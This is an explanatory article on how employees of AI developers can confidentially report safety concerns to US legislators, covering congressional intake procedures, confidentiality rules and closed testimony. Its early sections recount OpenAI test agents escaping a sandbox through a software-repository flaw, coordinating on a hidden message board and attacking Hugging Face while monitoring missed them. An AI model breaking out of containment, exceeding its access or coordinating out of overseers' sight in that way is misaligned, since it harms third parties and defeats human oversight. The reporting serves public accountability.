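# Confidential reporting by AI company employees to legislators

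## What AI employees know and why they might tell a legislator

Confidential reporting to a legislature means giving information about an employer to a lawmaker or the lawmaker's staff, who promise not to reveal the source. When the employer is an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, the information mostly concerns safety, such as how the company tests its systems, what went wrong during training, and how dangerous its own researchers think the next system is. It comes from insiders, meaning current or former employees and contractors who know non-public things about the developer's work. Insiders at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have the most to tell. Most of these companies are American, so the legislature is usually the United States Congress, although parliaments elsewhere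 face the same problem.

In 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees signed an open letter arguing that the public should be able to learn from insiders. According to NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'*, they wrote that the companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, which safety measures they have in place and how high the risks of various harms are, and that the companies have only weak duties to share some of it with governments. They also complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies, and that whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* quotes their argument that, until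 governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable". The signatories had some interest in saying this, so it is worth checking against what insiders have known.

### What insiders can see

The simplest thing an employee might report is that safety tests were rushed or skipped. In July 2024, three unnamed OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that the company had rushed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. One of them said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, as Ayag recounts in *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*. A spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the process had been stressful for staff. Someone outside OpenAI could have used the model for weeks without learning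 which account was right, because the dispute was about what had happened inside the company before the release.

Monitoring is even harder to observe from outside. Developers now train and test many models as agents, which are programs that work on long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A monitor is a second system that reads what the agent does, and often its chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), and alerts a human when something looks wrong. If the monitor was off during a training run, or never covered runs of that kind, the finished product won't show it. The people who set up the run know, as do those who would have received the alerts.

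Much the same is true of incidents that stay within a company's own network, and of its internal estimates of risk. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs. On 2 September 2026 Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives from Texas, wrote to the company about a security incident that summer, with questions that some of its employees could presumably answer. He was still asking who had rated the models involved, at what level and on what date, and how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised boundary. He also asked about reported cases of disconnected monitoring in earlier tests, which, he wrote, no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied.

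### The Hugging Face breach and the warnings before it

An incident in July 2026 prompted Casar's letter. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skill of several models with a test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in a sandbox, a computer environment without access to the outside world, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Outside investigators counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 that took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible,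 and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI has since disclosed a good deal about its own failures. According to its technical report of 26 August, agents in training runs started leaving one another notes in May in Artifactory, a service from which they could install software packages. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed both message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline and applied fixes, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI also acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal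 coding work, not on research runs like these.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary for general readers, adds that the leaders who handled the 5 July alarm were not aware of the message board or its significance. So a team inside OpenAI had seen something in May that the people running the response in July did not know about. A report from such a team to a legislator could inform Congress and, through the questions Congress then asks, the company's own leadership.

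In late September, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go forward as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said no additional security protocols followed. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. DT Next also ran the article, under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

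The Times reporters saw the messages, so the exchange itself is fairly well established, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the workers' word. The emails, as the newspaper described them, were about monitoring in general and do not show that anyone foresaw an attack on another company. OpenAI's later work gives the two employees' concerns some support. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company said in late October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the July events, although an attack that a monitor's builders have already studied is easier to detect than a new one. Casar first questioned OpenAI on 10 August. The company's reply of 31 August did not mention the employees' warnings, according to a letter that he and nineteen other House Democrats sent on 29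 October. By then the lawmakers were citing The New York Times for the warnings.

Outsiders found some things for themselves. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI answered that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what the company had described. Wiedermann-Moeller, however, could study only activity that touched systems outside OpenAI. To study events within OpenAI's own network, outsiders depended on whatever access the company chose to give. It invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour over a limited period, from 7 to 13 July in Forlini's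 account and from 26 June to 13 July in Casar's. Neither period covered the message-board activity in May.

### An engineer with something to report

Most of what insiders know will be less dramatic than this. Suppose an engineer in California works for a privately held frontier developer. She is one of twelve people who know that monitoring was off during a training run. As far as she can tell, this caused no harm, and she knows of no law that anyone broke.

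The engineer is invented, but the signatories of 2024 described the same difficulty. Her information bears on public safety, but it doesn't fit the usual idea of whistleblowing, in which an employee exposes a crime. Because her employer is private, laws written for employees of listed companies may not protect her. Only twelve people know the fact, so if one of them made it public, the employer would have a short list of suspects.

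She could begin with her employer, the only recipient able to switch the monitoring back on the same afternoon. The two OpenAI employees tried this. In September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of the technology, workers at several companies also urged their top executives to pause development, The Irish Times reported. The internal route is weakened by the fact that the executives who receive a warning also have a release date to meet. They also learn from an emailed warning who is worried, which matters if that person later reports the concern elsewhere.

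A regulator can investigate and, where a statute allows it, impose a fine. But in the summer of 2026 the United States had no regulator with general authority over frontier AI. Lau and colleagues report that the White House was still considering one in July. Existing agencies can act where a company's conduct falls under a law they already enforce, such as a law on securities or consumer deception. The engineer knows of no such violation, so it is unclear what she would ask an agency to do.

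Outside safety groups such as METR can probably judge what a gap in monitoring means better than any government office can. But they have no power over the company, and contact with them has its own risks, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in October 2026 suggests. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. Journalists can reach the public within days, but they cannot compel a company to hand over its records, and once they publish, the employer knows that somebody has talked.

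### What a legislature can and cannot do

A legislature can hold hearings, demand documents and testimony by subpoena (a legally binding order), and change the law. The power to change the law is the engineer's main reason to consider telling a legislator, who can take an interest in conduct that is lawful but perhaps should not be, whereas a regulator needs a rule that somebody has broken. Members of Congress were drafting rules for this field in July 2026. Lau and colleagues list a Senate bill on testing frontier models before deployment and a House bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Someone drafting such a bill would want to know how often developers train models with the monitoring off, and the engineer knows of at least one case.

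However, a legislature cannot fine the company for what it did or order it to rehire the engineer if she loses her job. Those powers belong to agencies and courts, acting under existing statutes. Legislators also have their own goals. One may want publicity more than a careful inquiry, or may lose interest when news coverage fades, and an insider has little control over the information once she has shared it.

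It also matters whether an employee tells one legislator or a committee, because in Congress the subpoena power belongs to committees and subcommittees. Their rules determine whether the chair can issue a subpoena alone or needs a vote. A single member can write letters, question witnesses at hearings, introduce bills and speak to the press, but cannot force a private company to answer. Casar, for example, asked OpenAI for the logs of the incident and did not get them. His letter of 2 September listed nine groups of questions that he regarded as still unanswered and set a new deadline of 15 September. Twenty members of the House signed the letter of 29 October, which put eleven sets of questions to the company, but a joint letter cannot compel a reply either.

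An insider can still make such a letter more useful. A member who knows that monitoring was off during a particular run can ask about that run and can tell whether the reply is complete. Otherwise the member has to ask general questions, which a company can answer with documents it has already published.

### Confidential and anonymous reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and promises not to reveal the name, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it. People often use the two words interchangeably. Many of the "anonymous sources" in newspapers, for example, are really confidential ones, because the reporter knows who they are.

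An anonymous report protects the engineer even if the recipient is careless or disloyal, because the recipient doesn't know her name. But the recipient cannot easily confirm that she works where she claims to, and may have no way to ask her a second question. She reports that monitoring was off. A legislator's aide would want to know for how long, who decided it, and whether other safeguards were running at the time, and may well set the report aside without answers. A confidential report solves both problems because the recipient knows who she is, but her safety then depends on the recipient's discretion.

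Either kind may be a staff-level report, which goes to the staff of a legislator or committee rather than into a hearing. If the committee wants formal evidence, it may hear the AI company employee in a closed session, which excludes the public and press and whose record is released only under the committee's rules. It may also accept anonymous testimony, in which the public does not learn the witness's name. The committee usually knows the name, so such a witness is confidential rather than anonymous as the terms are used here.

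### Three separate protections

An insider who asks whether she is "protected" may mean any of three things, and being protected in one sense is little indication that she is protected in the others.

An employee may want to keep her identity secret from her employer. Whether she can depends on how the recipient behaves and how many people could have known the fact she reported. Legislative privilege protects legislators and their aides from lawsuits and court questioning over legislative work, but it does not guarantee her secrecy because it belongs to them and not to the person who informs them.

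An employee may also want permission to disclose, meaning that her employer can't sue her under contract or trade secret law for what she tells the legislator. Employees of AI developers commonly sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal the employer's information. Some have also faced financial pressure to stay silent after leaving. OpenAI, for example, made departing staff choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement and losing their vested equity.

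The remaining protection is a remedy for retaliation, which includes dismissal, demotion, threats, lawsuits and any other harm an employer imposes because someone made a report. If a statute forbids retaliation for a report, the report is a protected disclosure, and the employee can go to an agency or a court for reinstatement or compensation. Some statutes also protect warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", meaning a serious and identifiable harm, even if nobody has broken a law. It is not obvious whether switched-off monitoring would count as such a danger, since the harm it might have allowed never happened.

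An unsigned note that nobody traces would keep the engineer's identity secret. But if her contract forbids the disclosure, she has still breached it and is safe only as long as nobody finds out. If her contract has an exception for reports to government bodies, including Congress, the company cannot sue her for breach. The exception alone would not stop the company from firing her, because American employers may generally dismiss staff for any reason that no law or contract rules out. A strong statute against retaliation would give her a claim after she was fired. It would not keep her name secret, because she would ordinarily have to bring the claim herself, and she could wait a long time for the result.

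Keeping an employee's name secret can make retaliation harder to prove. To win a retaliation case, she normally has to show that her employer knew or suspected that she had made the report. If the legislator's office has kept her name secret and the company dismisses her in what it calls a reorganisation, she may have trouble proving that the report had anything to do with it. If the company has instead worked through the twelve names and concluded that she made the report, she has better evidence for a lawsuit but has lost the secrecy she was relying on to prevent retaliation.

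## How legislative staff receive and check a confidential report

The United States Congress has no central office for receiving reports from insiders. The engineer has to choose among more than 500 personal offices and several dozen committees, and the first person to read her message may be a junior aide who mostly answers letters about pensions and passports. *Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower* (2022), by the whistleblower support group The Signals Network, warns that many congressional offices are overwhelmed and may be a poor first contact, because they lack official processes and need a lot of time to understand new information.

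### Choosing an office

A member's personal office is the easiest to reach. It exists partly to help constituents, so the engineer's representative and two senators have some reason to answer her. But a single member cannot force the company to hand over anything, as Casar found. Committee staff can do more, depending on which party they work for. Majority staff serve the committee's chair, who chooses what to investigate and can often issue a subpoena. Minority staff serve the ranking member, the most senior member from the other party, who can write letters and question witnesses but normally needs votes from the majority to compel an answer.

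Party also affects how eagerly staff take up a report. Minority staff have few tools besides publicity, which gives them a reason to use a striking story quickly. Majority staff can take longer to investigate, but may not want to if the facts would embarrass the chair's allies. Even Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who has worked with whistleblowers for many years, has ended up in partisan quarrels over them. *Senator Grassley Stresses Commitment to Whistleblowers* (Schweller, 2025) describes a floor speech he gave after critics attacked his handling of a Justice Department disclosure. Grassley said that his door was open to anyone but that he would not "jump at every allegation", and complained that Democrats had only just discovered the value of whistleblowers (Congressional Record, 2025). He accused House Democrats of making false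 charges about his help to FBI whistleblowers in a May 2026 speech, *Democrat Attacks Against Whistleblowers Are a Disgrace*. Both disputes concerned federal employees, and a report about an AI company might not divide the parties in the same way. The engineer still has reason to consider what an office stands to gain from her report before she tells the office her name.

Under House Rule XI, a committee's records belong to the House, every member has access to them, and the committee must keep them separate from the chair's own office files. A personal office's files, by long custom, belong to the member. It is unclear how far the rule covers working notes that one party's committee staff keep on their own sources, so the engineer may want to ask where her file will be kept and whether the other party's staff can open it. Her employer cannot request the file under the Freedom of Information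 Act, because the Act does not apply to Congress.

Senate offices publish different instructions. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley has a web form for reports of wrongdoing in federal agencies or misuse of public money, and asks for the agency's name and at least an email address, so that staff can request more information. The engineer has no agency to name, even though Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill for people in her position. Senator Ron Johnson's *Whistleblowers* page gives an email address at the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In 2020, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Whistleblowers* page listed an email address for the Republican chairman's staff and, separately, two forms for the Democratic ranking member's staff. One of the forms was anonymous and carried a warning that anonymity would make it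 harder to help. The committee's website still has an *Anonymous Whistleblower Disclosure Form*.

Representative Tim Walberg's office tells sources not to use work devices, to consider consulting a lawyer first, and not to submit "information barred from release" through its form. The last instruction makes sense for classified files, but an engineer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may reasonably wonder whether it covers everything she wants to report.

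### The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds

Walberg's warnings closely resemble those in the *Template Whistleblower Online Intake Form* of the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. This nonpartisan office has operated since 2020 and advises House members and committees on working with whistleblowers from government and private companies. It does not take reports or investigate them. If the engineer called it, she would get general guidance and a list of support organisations, but she would still have to find another office willing to take her report.

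The Ombuds has four employees and an annual budget of $1.25 million, according to *2025 Annual Report* by Devine, Jones and colleagues. In 2025 it advised 136 offices on individual cases, in 258 consultations. It answered 60 inquiries about individual cases in its first year, according to its *Annual Report 2020*, and gave 139 consultations in 2021, as Whistleblower Network News reported in *Two Years Later, House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds Reports Success*. These figures cover whistleblowers in every sector, and an office can consult more than once about the same person, so they are only a rough guide to how many people approach the House.

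Training is voluntary and limited. In 2025, 592 staff from 276 offices (57 per cent of all offices) took at least one of the Ombuds' courses, an average of about two people per participating office. Only 47 people completed the full certificate. In the Ombuds' year-end survey, 84 per cent of respondents felt more confident about working with whistleblowers, but only 39 per cent felt more confident about protecting their information, and 8 per cent said their office had strengthened its intake process. Only 15 per cent of those surveyed (107 people) responded, and they were probably more interested in the subject than the rest. Staff from several committees told the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2019), Congress's audit office, that direct experience was important for learning this work, and few offices are likely to have had much experience with insiders from AI companies.

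The Ombuds also closed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because its funding had lapsed. During those weeks, House staff could watch some recorded training but could not ask the Ombuds about a difficult report. Congress then funded it until 30 September 2026. A draft bill from the House Appropriations Committee (2026) kept the budget at $1.25 million for the following year. The committee sent its bill to the House in May as H.R. 9010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). When the House adopted its rules in 2021, the National Whistleblower Center noted that the Senate had no corresponding office.

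### First contact

The Ombuds' *Template Whistleblower Case Management Procedures* gives the fullest description of what should happen next. House offices can choose whether to adopt it. Since the template is public, the engineer can read it first and ask an office whether it follows these procedures.

Suppose she contacts a member who does follow it. From her own phone, she fills in an encrypted form on the member's website or sends a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that the House approved for staff in 2025. The first reader may be a caseworker or an intern, who has to recognise the message as a whistleblower matter and pass it to the manager the office has chosen for such cases. The process can fail at this first step. One respondent to the Ombuds' survey said that intake staff struggle to tell which letters might be whistleblower complaints, and they could easily mistake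 a message about a switched-off monitor for another opinion on AI.

If the aide recognises it, at least two people know her name. More may be able to find her name, because the web form for members' offices feeds into the system the offices use for all correspondence. Encryption protects the message in transit, but after that her confidentiality depends on who in the office can search the system. Under the template, offices should open a separate case file for each whistleblower in a secure tracking system and limit access to staff who need it.

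Before taking down her story, staff should then warn her that they cannot offer legal advice, that her employer may retaliate even though some laws protect people who talk to Congress, and that she should not contact the office from work. They then ask for basic facts, including where she works, what she wants to disclose, whether she has told anyone else and what she hopes the office will do. By the end of the conversation, the office has a record of her name, her employer and a summary of her claim.

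### Agreeing on confidentiality

Staff then settle the terms with the engineer. They ask whether she wants to be a confidential or a public source and what limits she wants on the use of her information. Under the Ombuds' *Whistleblower Intake Checklist*, they promise to let her review a letter or hearing material for accuracy and identifying details before they use it. They also tell her that no arrangement is completely secure. She should ask who else will learn her name, because the template makes the member, chair or ranking member responsible for the main decisions about whistleblower information, and an aide may not be able to keep her name from that person.

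Clause 21 of the House Code of Official Conduct partly backs the promise of confidentiality. According to the Ombuds's *Information Security Overview* (2021), it forbids members and staff to "knowingly and willfully disclose publicly" a whistleblower's identity, or information that would identify her, without her written consent. The ban does not apply if she has already made her identity public. A committee chair can also disclose it if two thirds of the committee vote that disclosure is in the public interest, which on most committees would take votes from both parties. The clause does not stop anyone from publishing the substance of a report, as long as it does not identify the source.

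This rule may not cover the engineer, because it applies to people who report under a federal law that gives them a right to make protected disclosures to Congress. In *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, the Ombuds acknowledges that technology workers have no whistleblower statute of their own, although more general laws on workplace safety or securities may cover some of them. The engineer knows of no violation of those laws. An office can still treat her as though clause 21 applied, but she would then be relying on the office's own policy. Under the Ombuds' *Template Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy*, an office assumes that whatever a whistleblower tells it is sensitive.

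The clause forbids only public disclosure, even when the whistleblower is plainly covered. An aide who privately mentioned her name to the company's lobbyist might not breach its wording. The clause does not bind senators, and the House votes on its rules again every two years. The National Whistleblower Center also points out that an office may fail to keep a whistleblower's confidence even while doing its best to help.

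### Documents and secure transfer

In *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers*, the Ombuds advises offices to avoid asking an employee for documents, because the employer might accuse her of theft and a court might call the staff as witnesses. Staff should first ask what happened and how she knows, then look for a safe way to obtain the evidence. Congress can receive and use trade secrets, but she may face legal restrictions on handing them over.

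The Ombuds' *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress* advises sources to give Congress a "roadmap" of documents it could request instead. The engineer might list the settings file for the training run, the log of alerts and the message approving the run. Copies that the company later hands over would bear no trace of her. But if staff requested one message by date and sender, the company would know that an insider had described it. Staff can hide the message in a wider request, such as one for all approvals of training runs that quarter, but a personal office cannot enforce the request, and a committee may wait months for a reply.

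If staff need a file from the employee, the Ombuds recommends sending her a link to upload it to an account under House control, so that the House's lawyers hear about any subpoena for it. They would not get that notice if staff opened her private cloud folder instead. Files also carry metadata, such as tracked changes or a phone's location, which staff should remove before sharing anything outside the office. Once staff receive the file, the office's record includes it and perhaps her account name, and technical support staff who never spoke to her may be able to see that record.

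### Checking a technical claim

For an ordinary report, the Ombuds' *Whistleblower Committee Starter Pack* advises staff to ask the source for a timeline and a summary of the evidence, look for other witnesses and earlier investigations, and question third parties if the source agrees. Most of this is difficult in the engineer's case.

Staff can probably confirm that the engineer works for the company, from a pay slip or a video call with her badge in view. Confirming that the monitor was off is harder. A second witness would help a great deal. Public Citizen's *2018 Whistleblower Summit* (2018) describes a panel at which Krista Boyd, then general counsel to the Democratic minority on the House oversight committee, said that having more than one whistleblower helps to show that a problem is systemic. But the only other witnesses are the eleven colleagues who also know. If staff approach one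 of them, that person learns that somebody has talked and may tell the company. If the engineer approaches a colleague herself, she takes the same risk, and the colleague can name her.

Then staff have to find out whether the gap mattered. The company might have switched the monitor off for a ten-minute test, sealed the agent off from every network, or had people read the logs afterwards. Or it might have let a capable agent run for days with internet access and nobody watching. A lawyer on a committee's staff might not know what to ask to tell these cases apart. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, observes that often only a model's builders have the information and expertise to identify its risks (LawAI). The engineer is one of those builders, but staff are trying to check the engineer's own claim, and they cannot easily consult the others without alerting the company.

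GAO has technical specialists and can assist committees, but the House spending bill for 2027 would cut its budget by 25 per cent, to $611.9 million, Roll Call (2026) reported. Outside researchers often know more about current systems, but some depend on the companies for access, as METR and Redwood Research did when OpenAI invited them to study the Hugging Face breach, and many have friends at the companies. An expert can unintentionally reveal who the engineer is by asking a friend whether the story sounds right.

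Staff can keep her name out of these conversations, but the Ombuds warns that a whistleblower's "facts are their signature". If only three of the twelve people also know who approved the run, an expert who repeats that detail would cut the employer's list of possible sources from twelve to three. Staff could instead ask what an expert would want to know about any developer that trained an agent without a monitor. The expert would probably ask how capable the model was, what tools it had and how long the run lasted. Staff could then put those questions to the engineer and judge her answers themselves. They would get a less certain opinion, but the expert would not need to know which company it concerned or that there was a source.

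Staff will often have to settle for a claim that seems plausible and ask the company about it. Sending the same question to several developers would make it less obvious that the report came from inside one of them. But the question would have to be general enough to fit them all, which would make it easier to evade.

### Reports that come through a lawyer or a support group

The engineer could keep her name from Congress by using a go-between. The Government Accountability Project and Whistleblower Aid are non-profit organisations whose lawyers represent whistleblowers. Whistleblower Aid represented Frances Haugen, who took Facebook's internal documents to Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. The AI Whistleblower Initiative focuses on insiders at AI companies. A lawyer can write to a committee on behalf of "a current employee", confirm that she works at the company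 and pass questions back and forth. What she tells her lawyer in order to get legal advice is generally privileged, meaning that a court will not normally force either of them to reveal it. What she tells other people at a support organisation may not be privileged, so she should find out early whether the person she is talking to is acting as her lawyer.

Insiders at OpenAI have used a lawyer in this way, though to deal with an agency and not directly with Congress. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that unnamed insiders had complained to the SEC about the company's employment agreements. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) says that nine days later five senators wrote to OpenAI about those agreements and about rushed safety tests, which the Post had also reported. The insiders' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, then told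 the Post that the senators' requests did not go far enough, which allowed his clients' side to be argued in public without naming them.

Staff can question a source through her lawyer, but they lose a good deal by not asking her directly. An aide on the phone with an engineer could interrupt to ask whether she had seen the monitor's settings herself or heard about them secondhand. Through a lawyer, the answer may take a week and come back in cautious legal language. Staff may also mistake one source for two if a lawyer and a support group both pass on her story. One compromise is a call in which the lawyer vouches for her and she answers questions without giving her name. Her voice and what she knows could still identify her, but fewer people would have a written record of who she is.

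### Use, referral and follow-up

The manager decides whether to pursue the report and records the decision in the case file. Under the template, an office considers whether the matter is within its jurisdiction, is urgent and points to a systemic problem, and perhaps whether the source is a constituent. No rule obliges an office to act. The engineer's report concerns a danger that, as far as she knows, has caused no harm, and the office may instead prioritise the case of a constituent who has just lost her job for reporting fraud. If the office drops the engineer's case, it should tell her and suggest other places to go. The office keeps her file, although the Ombuds' guidance recognises a right to request its deletion.

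If the office goes ahead, it might ask the company for a briefing, send a letter or draft legislation, and a committee could hold a hearing or take a transcribed interview. The Ombuds advises staff to get the employee's permission before they share anything outside the office that could identify her. Her review of a draft letter is particularly useful because she can spot harmless-looking phrases, such as the internal name of the run, that would identify her team.

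Staff may also suggest a referral. Inspectors general, the usual choice for federal employees, investigate government agencies and their contracts, so one might investigate the engineer's employer if it had misled an agency that was buying its models. None has general authority over a private AI company, and the engineer knows of no violation to take to a regulator such as the SEC. The Ombuds generally prefers that the source approach an agency herself, with a lawyer, and tells offices to get her consent before they refer her report. A referral in her name lets more people know who she is and creates a second file that the congressional office does not control. GAO found that agencies generally discuss the risks with people who report to them, but serving as a witness may still reveal who they are.

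After this, the office should give the engineer a regular contact, tell her when to expect news and ask from time to time whether her employer has retaliated. Asking about retaliation matters most for the many AI workers who are not US citizens. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that an employer can retaliate through a worker's visa sponsorship, and that courts cannot always step in before the harm is done. The template also includes a letter that staff can send to warn an employer that retaliating against a congressional witness is illegal. Sending it would be a mistake while the company still does not know who the engineer is, because the letter would reveal her identity.

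The office may need her help again when the company answers. If the company says that monitoring "operated as intended" throughout the year, she can tell staff whether that is true of the run she knows about, and perhaps which document would settle it. Each exchange adds to the messages on her phone and the entries in the office's file. If her contact has changed jobs by then, as congressional aides often do, a new aide will have to read the file and will learn her name.

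## Anonymous and closed testimony

By this stage a few aides have heard the engineer's story and taken notes. A committee usually needs a better record than those notes if it wants to quote her in a report or put her account to the company as evidence. It can question her in private or in public, with or without an oath, and each choice affects how many people learn her name.

### Six ways to give evidence

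The table shows the usual practice in Congress, starting with the form that reveals least about the witness.

| Form | Who knows the name | Penalty for lying | Who asks the questions | Who can release the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsworn briefing | The staff and members present | False-statements law, if part of a committee inquiry | Anyone in the room | Whoever holds the notes |
| Transcribed interview | Committee members and staff, the stenographer | False-statements law | Usually staff of both parties | Usually the chair |
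| Deposition | Committee members and staff, the stenographer | Perjury | Members and committee lawyers from both parties | In the House, the chair and ranking member, or the committee if they disagree |
| Closed session | The committee, its staff and, in the House, any member who attends | Perjury if sworn, otherwise false-statements law | Members, and staff if the committee allows it | The committee |
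| Public testimony with name or face hidden | The committee and some staff | As in a closed session | Members, and sometimes staff | The testimony is already public; the committee holds back the name |
| Open testimony | Everyone | As in a closed session | Members, and sometimes staff | Already public |

The false-statements law, section 1001 of the federal criminal code, carries up to five years in prison. It covers statements made in investigations and reviews under a committee's authority, even if the engineer is not under oath. It probably doesn't cover a conversation with one member's personal office. Perjury also carries up to five years, but only a sworn witness can commit it. In either case a prosecutor would have to prove that she lied, so it is not a crime if she honestly misremembers how long the monitor was off.

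A briefing produces no transcript that could leak, but staff who later quote the employee have only their notes, which are weak evidence against a written denial from the company. In a transcribed interview, which is voluntary, a stenographer records every word, and lawyers for the two political parties normally take turns questioning the employee. The committee can publish the transcript without her name, though it would also have to edit any answers that could identify her.

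A deposition is much like an interview, except that the witness is under oath and the committee can compel her to come. Under the House's deposition rules, she may bring her own lawyer, but lawyers for anyone else, including her employer, may not attend. If the chair or the ranking member objects in writing to publishing the transcript, the committee decides. A Senate committee's power to take depositions depends on its own rules or on a resolution of the full Senate.

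An interview or a deposition is probably better for the engineer than any hearing. Neither requires a public announcement, so her employer may not find out about it. Both parties also ask questions, which makes it harder for either one to dismiss her account later as the other's invention. But two sets of staff learn her name, and one of them may have no interest in her complaint.

She could also submit a short sworn statement in writing, which House committees may accept for the record. The committee decides whether the statement is relevant, and nobody can immediately ask her a follow-up question. Committees of the UK and Australian parliaments can also take written evidence without publishing the author's name.

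### Closed hearings in the House

House hearings are open to the public and to cameras unless the committee votes to close them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), a committee with a majority of its members present may close a hearing by recorded vote if disclosing the evidence would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information, or violate a law or a House rule. These narrow grounds do not include trade secrets or a witness's fear of losing her job.

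A chair who wanted to help the engineer would have to show that her testimony falls under one of these grounds. National security might apply if the unmonitored model was good at hacking. The chair could also argue that an open hearing would break clause 21, the House's ban on exposing whistleblowers, although that clause may not cover her.

Rule XI also allows a committee to close a hearing when evidence may "defame, degrade, or incriminate" someone. A witness can claim this about her own testimony, and on some committees a majority of the members present can then close the hearing, even if only two are present. Evidence that a named manager approved a run without monitoring might well qualify. However, the same rule directs the committee to let the person she accuses appear as a witness, so the manager could learn about her evidence from the committee even though it closed the hearing to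 protect him.

A closed hearing also gives a witness only partial privacy. The chair normally has to announce its date, place and subject a week ahead, although the committee can shorten the notice. House members who are not on the committee may attend unless the full House votes to exclude them. A witness from outside government has to file a CV and a list of related federal grants and foreign payments, which the committee publishes within a day of her appearance. The committee first makes any redactions it considers necessary for her privacy or security, but a CV without her name could still identify her among a dozen engineers.

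The engineer cannot veto the release of her closed testimony, and she cannot get a copy of it unless the committee authorises it. The committee can release the testimony by an ordinary vote as long as a majority of its members are present, a requirement also listed by Co-Equal, a group that advises congressional staff on oversight. On a committee of 40, that means 21 members present and as few as 11 votes. If clause 21, which requires a two-thirds vote, doesn't cover the engineer, those 11 votes could be enough to reveal her name. If the committee never releases the record, House rules generally keep it sealed for 50 years.

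### Closed meetings in the Senate

The Senate's rules suit her better. Under paragraph 5 of Senate Rule XXVI, a committee may close a meeting, or a series of meetings on one subject lasting up to fourteen days, for any of six reasons. One is that the evidence will "disclose the identity of any informer or law enforcement agent". It is unclear whether "informer" covers someone who tells a legislature about lawful conduct, but a committee could reasonably read it that way. The list also includes evidence that would injure a person's professional standing, and some trade secrets that the government has obtained in confidence. The engineer's testimony could arguably fall under all three.

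Senators may debate in private whether to close a meeting, but they must vote on it in public, and a majority of the committee must agree. An attentive lobbyist would know from the vote that a closed meeting was about to happen. Rule XXVI also requires a full transcript or recording of even closed meetings, unless a majority of the members vote to do without one. That exception could help the engineer by leaving no record to release later, but the committee would again have nothing to quote. If there is a record, the committee's own rules determine who can release it.

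Under Senate Rule XXIX, a senator who reveals the confidential business of the Senate or its committees and offices can be expelled, and an employee who does so can be dismissed and punished for contempt. Unlike the House's clause 21, the Senate rule protects the substance of confidential proceedings and applies regardless of which law covers the witness.

However, the Senate has rarely used this power against its own members. It censured Timothy Pickering in 1811 for reading secret documents aloud in open session, and Benjamin Tappan in 1844 for giving a newspaper confidential papers about a treaty to annex Texas. It has never expelled anyone for a leak, and expulsion takes a two-thirds vote. The rule is a greater threat to junior staff, who are much easier to dismiss.

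### Screens and altered voices: the tax hearings of 1997

Congress has sometimes let witnesses testify in public without revealing their identities. In September 1997 the Senate Finance Committee, under its Republican chairman William Roth, held three days of hearings on the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Several current employees testified from behind screens with their voices distorted. Jennifer Long, a Houston revenue agent, chose to testify openly. Witnesses told the committee that managers judged staff by how much they seized and collected, and that the agency targeted people who could not afford to fight back.

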